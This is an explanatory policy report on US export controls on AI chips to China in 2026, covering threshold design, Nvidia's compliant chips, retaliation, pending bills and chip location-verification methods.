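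A simple model shows how long it could take for the controls to backfire. Suppose that without controls, China would import 3 million H100e a year and make 1 million, and its production would grow 50% a year. Suppose also that controls stop the imports but raise that growth rate.

| Growth in Chinese production under controls | China's yearly supply exceeds the no-controls case | China's accumulated supply exceeds the no-controls case |
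|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | in year 7 | in year 9 |
| 75% a year | in year 5 | in year 7 |
| 50% a year (no effect) | never | never |

The answer depends mostly on how much extra growth the controls cause, which nobody has measured. The model leaves out any limit on machines and any growth in imports, both of which would push the dates back.

The case for the controls also depends on how much the early years matter. Some AI developers expect models to start building their own successors soon, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group sees the dispute over this prospect as the central disagreement in the debate. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, a few years of chip scarcity in China could be worth facing a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If progress is gradual, as Huang expects, the stronger Huawei matters more.

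### Why China's leaders might accept a shortage

Selling chips to China could make it dependent on them, which is an argument for selling but can also be a reason for China not to buy. Louis-Vincent Gave, the head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, according to The Korea Times. Once Chinese customers are hooked, Gave said, "we have power over them." Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, thinks Chinese officials have already decided that China cannot depend on technology from democratic countries.

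A shortage also helps the government's industrial policy. It guarantees that someone will buy every working Ascend chip and makes private companies help fix the chips' problems. China's current five-year plan emphasizes domestic innovation and resilience, according to Steven Hai, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. If Chinese models stay only about half a year behind American ones, the government may consider that lag acceptable in exchange for independence, especially since it focuses on industrial uses of AI.

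AI developers bear most of the harm from the chip shortage. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it needed the compute for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal that chip shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Hindustan Times reports that an investor in Shanghai worries top engineers will leave the country for better access to chips. These losses could outlast the shortage, and they would be much more serious if AI progress sped up before China had enough chips.

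China's leaders may also hope to avoid the choice. The ChinaTalk podcast *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discussed whether Xi Jinping would respond to the November 2026 rule by escalating or by betting that he could again persuade Trump to loosen the controls.

### Retaliation

China has export controls of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets inside electric motors, disk drives and guided missiles. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. The ban came the day after the United States announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory.

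In October 2025 China went further and announced that some foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a license, much like the American rules on foreign-made chips. China suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met a few weeks later, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Retaliation can therefore weaken American controls directly, as well as hurt American manufacturers.

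China's commerce ministry called the November 2026 rule on rented compute an abuse of export controls. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep the United States from fully committing to strict enforcement. For lithography machines, ChinaTalk suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely than a sudden one to set off another rare-earths crisis. However, a gradual restriction would give Chinese companies more time to stockpile machines.

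China's controls can backfire in the same way as American ones. In July 2025, three months after China first restricted several rare earths, the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China keeps most of its leverage in the meantime.

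## Must the controls keep changing to keep working?

Controls on chips have to change every year or two to keep working. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the rules, and Chinese companies have moved to whatever source of compute the rules left open. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted better, and the oldest, from 2019, still works. In early December 2026 Congress was close to putting several controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to loosen but harder for officials to update.

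### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The October 2022 rule restricted a data-center chip only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800, on the scale BIS now calls TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so it needed a license.

Nvidia only had to get under one of the limits. It kept the A100's processor, slowed the chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it changed the H100 in the same way and sold that version as the H800. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as the best ones in American data centers.

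| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | Nvidia could sell it to China without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | no |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | until April 2025 |

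The H800's slower links made training harder but did not prevent it. They affected only traffic between chips in the same server, and connections between servers are slower anyway. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, assigning 20 of the 132 cores on each chip to moving data.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link test and relied on TPP and performance density instead. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls begins for most chips. That tier also covers slower chips if their density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is only 2.9 because its die is so large (814 square millimeters). Since the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which the rules had never restricted.

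The 2023 rule did what BIS intended for training, because the H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing speed. But for a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H20's memory is fast enough to generate up to 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 for the H100. This advantage mattered more after 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models by trial and error, which takes a lot of inference. In April 2025, after Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year, the US government required a license for it and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

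### What wears a fixed rule down

Buyers as well as sellers adapt to the controls. When Chinese companies could no longer legally import the best chips, they smuggled them or rented them abroad. BIS did not restrict renting until November 2026.

Technological change can also work against China, because a fixed limit leaves legal chips further behind the best American chips as those improve. A TPP limit of 4,800 was 30% of the H100's TPP in 2022, but it is 9% of the B300's and about 3% of the new Nvidia Rubin's.

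But developers also learn to do more with each chip. If better methods had kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, one chip at the limit could do in December 2026 what took about 75 such chips in October 2022. So a fixed limit becomes stricter over time as a way to preserve the US lead, but looser as a way to keep a particular ability, such as running a surveillance model, out of reach.

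China's own chips have also passed the limit. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000. Refusing to sell China an American chip with a TPP of 5,000 still leaves it with fewer chips, but China can now make chips that powerful itself.

### Other places to set the limit

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, thinks the performance limit on chips sold to China should depend on what China can make. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued against basing the limit on American technology, for example by selling China the fourth-best American chip or one half as fast as the best. Moolenaar's SCALE Act, introduced in April 2026, would permit chips with up to 110% of the performance of those China already makes in volume. "In volume" could mean enough to meet 25% of China's yearly demand, according to Ripon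 Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

The table compares the limits by processing speed alone.

| Basis of the limit | Limit today (TPP) | An Nvidia chip under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in October 2023 | 4,800, lower for dense chips | H20 |
| Fixed in January 2026, with a license | 21,000 | H200 |
| Half the speed of the best American chip | 27,000 if that is the B300, 70,000 if it is Rubin | B30A, or the B300 itself |
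| 110% of the Ascend 950 | 8,800 | H20, or a new chip up to 3.7 times as fast |

A limit that rises with the American frontier could loosen quickly. Nvidia's Rubin is more than twice as fast as the B300 it replaces. If the limit were half the speed of Nvidia's best chip, the move to Rubin would give China access to the B300, even if Huawei had made no progress.

Moolenaar's limit would avoid that, but officials would have to know what Chinese factories produce. In 2025 US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. Officials would also have to define demand. Chinese companies bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, so if demand means purchases, a quarter of it is 1 million. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so the chip would barely qualify. It would not qualify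 if officials also counted the chips that Chinese companies wanted but could not get.

The limit would also rise whenever Huawei improved. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should have a TPP of about 16,000, and a limit of 110% of that would allow exports of the H200. Supporters could call this a strength, since Nvidia could compete with each new Huawei chip. A familiar weakness is that memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength, is not among Ripon Advance's examples of what officials would measure, which are processing power, link speed and memory capacity.

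Unlike a limit on each chip, a cap on total volume would deal with large numbers of older chips. BIS already caps H200-class exports at half of each chip's American shipments. If it applied that cap to every American chip, China could get half as many as the United States. The SCALE Act's cap is much tighter. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar introduces SCALE Act to create objective chip export standards*, BIS would by default deny exports that brought the AI hardware adversaries control above 5% of the US total.

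Epoch AI's customs data suggests that China already has about 14% as much computing power as the United States. Taken at face value, the 5% test would therefore block almost every sale from the first day, whatever the performance limit allowed. A cap also would not stop smuggling, and it requires a reliable count of China's chips. ChinaTalk's 90% range for that count ran from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e.

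Controls on machines and memory would permit any chip sale, so they wouldn't limit this year's chip imports. Their advantage is that manufacturers can't easily design around them. The United States and the Netherlands have kept extreme-ultraviolet lithography out of China since 2019, and the House Select Committee on the CCP credits this success to imposing the restriction early and on the whole country.

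For the previous generation of lithography machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, BIS mostly restricted sales to particular factories. China's share of the Dutch company ASML's DUV sales then rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. A factory can also buy its machines before officials decide that it is advanced. The committee cites Huali Microelectronics, which was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometer production line in Shanghai but was not on the Entity List.

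Even these controls need updating. BIS made no substantive changes to its rules on chipmaking machines after December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026). The domestic share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to Chinese reports cited by the committee. Huawei has also worked around part of the memory shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR.

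### Two scenarios for 2028

The best-known recent argument for tightening the controls is *2028*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. The paper describes two possible outcomes and recommends policies for reaching one of them.

In the first scenario, the United States acts against smuggling, rented compute and distillation, and closes gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major new model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American developers have time to fix software flaws before Chinese hackers can use an equally good model to find them.

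In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Because Chinese companies can buy, smuggle or rent American chips for themselves, Huawei and Alibaba have older chips to spare for data centers abroad, where they compete on price.

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it restricted Chinese access to American compute more tightly. The present ratio is five or seven to one. But Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Adoption, distillation and foreign sales differ between them along with the controls, so the comparison can't show how much of the 12 to 24 months would come from chips. The United States has also moved toward the first scenario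 since May by restricting rented compute.

Skeptics mostly accept that controls can slow China down. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points to the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom. Those controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. The forum, a Washington policy institute, expects the same of chip controls and warns that American companies could lose foreign customers and spend more on compliance. Anthropic is also asking for a delay, of one or two years, so the disagreement is over how much that delay is worth. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and without that expectation the case for accepting these costs is much weaker.

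Controls can also affect the companies that call for them. The forum notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's own models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities.

### The bills in Congress

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense authorization bill. They are the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with chip tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

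| Bill | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking machines and their servicing, and bring allies into line | Cleared for the defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS authority over rented compute | Passed the House 369 to 22 in January, not the Senate |
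| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first claim on AI chips | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defense bill |
| SCALE Act | Tie the limit to Chinese production | Introduced in April |

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the first two have a good chance. The final text was not yet public, but Senate leader John Thune said it might appear over the weekend of December 5 (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Thune wanted to combine the defense bill with a bill to fund the government, whose money runs out on December 11, and some Democrats wanted the package to cut off funding for the war with Iran.

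Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

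As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block a license before the Commerce Department approved it, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The later version that Eastland describes bars Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the licensed H200s, outright for at least 18 months. BIS doesn't allow those sales now, and Trump has said he opposes them, so the bar would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind before the middle of 2028. The bill also has provisions against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, which could give the November 2026 rule firmer legal support even if the Senate never votes on the Remote Access Security Act.

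The GAIN AI Act failed after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the act would revive parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to reserve at least half of American companies' AI chips for domestic users. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule, which does not allow H200 exports to China to delay American orders.

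The MATCH Act would do the most to change the long-term gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as it stood in April would ban sales of immersion DUV lithography machines to all of China. It would also name five companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, whose factories and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for export licenses. The US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, the government would apply US law to their companies' machines.

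Servicing could matter more than new sales. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, but American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at advanced factories. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without such help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for another employer. Parts are the bigger problem, because a DUV machine periodically needs a new laser and the usual suppliers are Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to replace those suppliers.

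Negotiators have since softened this part of the bill. ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face a complete ban. How much the MATCH Act slows SMIC would then depend on how many permits officials choose to grant, and the bill's sponsors wanted to remove that kind of discretion.

If controls are put into law, as in the MATCH Act, no president could drop them alone, but Congress would also have to act to remove any that new technology had made pointless. BIS could still add controls of its own. The law would work best as a minimum, which suits lithography because the important machines change slowly. A chip threshold in law could be out of date within two years, so a ban with an end date makes more sense for chips.

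### What constant change costs

Companies complained about the first rule almost immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on it, covering 78 topics. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that others would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified parts of the rule in 2023.

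Commenters also asked for more warning. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking machines and parts. Samsung's rush to ship memory to China before the December 2024 deadline supports that argument. Frequent rule changes therefore have to come with little warning, which makes them harder for businesses to plan for.

Licensing adds to the uncertainty. To sell H200s to China, American companies had to reserve factory capacity without knowing whether the US and Chinese governments would allow the shipments.

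Allied governments bear some of the costs of the controls but don't make the decisions. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to restrict their own companies. American toolmakers reply that they gave up this business years ago while foreign rivals kept it. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing tools in China provides up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

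In 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix equip their memory factories in China, and then approved shipments one year at a time. The rules for Malaysia's data centers have changed three times in less than two years, most recently with the license requirement of November 2026. The United States needs Malaysian customs officers to stop smugglers and Dutch officials to police ASML, so losing their goodwill could directly weaken the controls.

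### The Affiliates Rule

Controls that officials can change quickly are also easy to trade away. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name.

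Six weeks later BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its new restrictions on rare earths. Under the Federal Register (2025) notice, the rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026.

The Affiliates Rule did not return, because BIS extended its suspension. In late September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the trade truce with China would now run until January 10, 2027. BIS had said nothing about the rule, so companies could only assume that its suspension would continue too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS published the extension on November 9, the last day of the original suspension, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. The extension did not change the rule itself. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January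 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, though the new date matches the truce.

BIS expected the first suspension of the rule to save roughly 120 hours of form-filling, based on 245 license applications at about half an hour each. But most of the work of complying would be finding out who owns each foreign customer, because the government's list of restricted names would no longer be complete.

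The rule would also miss Aivres, a California server company owned by the blacklisted Inspur, because it applies only to foreign companies. It could cover the other Inspur subsidiaries that reportedly supplied a server manufacturer in Malaysia. The STOP Shells Act, which the House Select Committee supports, would put the Affiliates Rule into law, so a president could no longer suspend it just by having BIS issue a notice. That would protect the rule from trade talks, but it would also remove a concession the United States has twice exchanged for access to rare earths.

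## How could chips and their users be tracked?

A trusted server can estimate how far away an AI chip is by timing the chip's reply to a coded challenge. This is cheap and would make smuggling harder, but it can't show who owns the chip or who is using it. That takes company records for the owner and a cloud provider's customer records for the user. In early December 2026 no US law required chips to report their location. Congress was close to passing such a requirement, and Nvidia had announced that it would make cloud companies abroad use its tracking software.

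### Location, owner and user

Smuggling, front companies and rentals pose different problems, so a tool that solves one may be useless for the others. A smuggled chip is in the wrong country. A chip that a Chinese company buys through a front company may be in a permitted country but have the wrong owner. A rented chip can be in a permitted country and have a lawful owner, so that only the customer is a problem.

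*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates tools that BIS, exporters or private auditors could introduce within about a year. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgment of how hard each tool is to evade, made without testing the tools.

| Tool | What it checks | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Location | High | Works only on chips that are installed and switched on |
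| On-site inspection | Location | High | Few inspectors, and sites can stage equipment |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Needs a register of chips |
| Live video tours | Location | Medium | Fake video |
| Shipping documents | Where a chip was sent | Low | Forgery |
| Know-your-customer checks (KYC) | Owner | Medium | Hidden owners |
| Audits of rented compute | User, and how much they use | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |
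| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Purpose | Low | Front companies |

### Measuring distance by signal delay

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the method. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and stores it in a protected part of the chip.
2. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
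3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. No other device has the key, so no other device can produce the signature.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
5. The landmark calculates the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the calculation is:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

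If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the landmark. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometers and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometers. Shanghai is only about 1,400 kilometers from Osaka, but the larger radius covers most of East Asia. The owner has then failed to show that the chip is outside China, though the result doesn't prove that it is in China.

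Only a fast reply is useful evidence of a chip's location, so export officials can set a time limit and investigate any chip that misses it. A smuggler gains nothing by slowing replies down. Delays would matter to someone trying to pinpoint a chip. In one experiment that IAPS cites, researchers who added delays could shift a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

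Speeding replies up is harder. A smuggler could lease a private fiber line to avoid congestion and detours, but a signal would still take about 7 milliseconds each way through a straight cable from Shanghai to Osaka. A radio or laser link could in theory cover the distance in about 4.6 milliseconds, almost exactly the time a signal takes from Tokyo, though converting the signal would add some delay. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the doubt. Officials could also assume that every signal moves at the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS expects that chips in their declared locations would then often fail the test, perhaps more than half the time.

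The method suits the main smuggling routes because of their geography. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A landmark in Singapore could therefore rule out China for any chip that replied within about 19 milliseconds, and a chip in neighboring Johor should need only a few. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. For chips near a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding data about the network's structure to support the estimate.

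Signal delay typically locates a computer to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. GPS is far more precise, often to within a few meters, but its signals don't reliably reach inside data centers, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them.

### Cost, hardware and limits

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. IAPS had earlier expected a few dozen servers to be enough, at a total cost below $1 million for several years. Even the highest estimate is small for Nvidia, whose data-center business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes.

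The method probably needs no new hardware. The H100 already has a security module that can store a key and sign messages, and researchers have demonstrated a basic version on that chip. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock either, because the landmark can do the timing.

The test can't find a chip that is in a crate or a warehouse. A Chinese buyer could also keep a smuggled chip off the internet, so officials would have to know which chips should be replying and treat a missing reply as a warning sign.

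Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China, so the measured distance would no longer show where the chip was. Hackers could also take over the landmarks. One study cited by IAPS found that controlling a third of them was enough to move a computer's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. An intelligence agency might manage such attacks, but most smugglers would find it easier to look for untracked chips.

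### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software for monitoring large groups of its chips. Installation was optional, and the software could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to save energy and find failing parts. An Nvidia official also said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

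The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. It can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The chip records its firmware and settings and signs the record with a built-in certificate, then an Nvidia service compares the record with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand. Nvidia supports them on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H20 and H200, so the software can't check many of the chips smuggled so far.

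In early November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be its official partners, who get preferential access to chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that customers did not by default have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted the data would ask customers directly.

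On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is supposed to let these companies prove their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos* (2026). Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

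Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than 2% of the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 alone. The new requirement should raise that number, but it might not cover front companies and resellers that never run a cloud service.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Members of both parties sponsored a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026.

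The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced chips, using whatever techniques are feasible when the bill becomes law. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It is one of three bills now cleared for the annual defense bill. In November the Trump administration discussed the three bills with lawmakers but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

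Eastland says the version headed for the defense bill requires either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. The difference could matter a lot, because a signed reply from a chip is hard to fake, while a company that sends its chips to China can keep listing them in its inventory.

Nvidia has opposed the bill. In July 2025 industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to study whether tracking was technically feasible before requiring it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the time, the bill gave companies 180 days to comply, and critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key. By one IAPS estimate,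 the work could take as little as six months.

Nvidia's own software has since weakened the argument that tracking isn't feasible, at least for newer chips. If the final text keeps the 180-day deadline and the president signs it in December, companies will have until about June 2027 to comply.

### Back doors and buyers' trust

On July 31, 2025, shortly after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and asked whether the chip contained back doors. They were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" features, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

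Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers later found serious flaws in the system.

The comparison is weak for location checks. The chip only signs a random number, so its reply reveals its identity and approximate distance from the landmark, but not the data it is processing. No one can use the reply to switch the chip off. Nvidia itself distinguishes hidden hardware controls from optional software that customers knowingly install.

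The objection is much stronger against region locking, in which a chip slows down or stops working if it can't prove that it is in a permitted country. A network fault or a successful attack could then disable a hospital's computers or a whole data center. IAPS discusses region locking as a possible later step, and the remote shutdown it describes is the kind of control Nvidia warns about.

Foreign buyers might distrust American chips even if the tracking were harmless. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that the Chip Security Act could erode the trust that supports American dominance of the chip market. It also criticizes the draft bill for not explaining what happens if someone breaks into a chip's secure area or fakes its signals.

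Supporters of the bill think tracking could increase exports, because BIS could approve sales to riskier countries if it could confirm that the chips stayed there. BIS tried something similar in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, some data-center operators could get a general authorization if they showed that their chips had not left the country, and BIS named signal delay as one way to do so.

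For now, buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives to American chips, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. They will have more choice if Chinese chipmakers start exporting in volume. The H20 dispute suggests that tracking would give Chinese officials another reason to keep American chips out.

### Inspectors and dummy servers

Before an inspection, the company sends a list of its chips' serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspector then checks a random sample and compares it with export records.

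The Super Micro case shows how a company can cheat an inspection. Prosecutors say the smugglers sent the real servers to China and filled the site with non-working copies bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and making sure the machines run. Inspectors could also have each server sign a cryptographic challenge, which a dummy can't do.

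BIS has too few people for this work, and that would still be true with the 65 export-control officers it may have abroad by the end of 2027. According to customs records, 28% of AI compute has gone outside the United States since 2022. If the same share of Nvidia's output goes abroad, each officer would have about 25,000 new chips to watch every year, along with many other controlled goods.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. Auditors could do some checks by video, telling staff which rack to open or asking them to hold up a code to show that the picture is live. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so video works best as a follow-up to other evidence.

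Insiders can report chip smuggling that inspectors miss. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still had to vote on it. Under the bill, a Super Micro employee whose information led to a $100 million fine could have received at least $10 million.

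### A register of chips

An inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site, but BIS has no complete list. Its licensing and export records show what companies shipped but don't cover later sales. Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors as well as directly to users, and distributors sell to many small resellers. Under US law, Nvidia is generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips.

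A central register would hold each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every resale. Manufacturers already keep some of this information. Gigabyte traced the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer, but only after reporters had discovered the rack.

With a register, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy, consulate or trade office. Owners would use a major shipping company so that officials could see where each package came from. The burden should be small, because data centers are used to swapping chips. In one study, a supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults.

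A few requests can reveal a large loss:

Chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips requested)

Nvidia could not find about 37% of the chips that Megaspeed had imported. If those chips had gone to China and BIS had asked about ten of Megaspeed's chips at random, it would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If only 1% of the chips were missing, BIS would need to ask about roughly 300 to have a 95% chance.

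A register also needs foreign governments' help, because most resales happen outside the United States. The November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centers in Southeast Asia. These reports show where chips first arrive, but not whether they stay there.

Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and electricity use would help with that problem. An H200 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, so a company that had secretly shipped 50,000 of them elsewhere would use about 60 megawatts less than expected from its imports. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

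### Finding the owner

Know-your-customer checks (KYC) start with documents. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that in high-risk cases sellers collect:

- the buyer's legal name, registration number and address
- its parent companies, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, with the size of each stake
- the names of its executives, directors and large shareholders
- where it will install the chips and what it will use them for
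- a signed promise not to use them for military purposes or weapons of mass destruction

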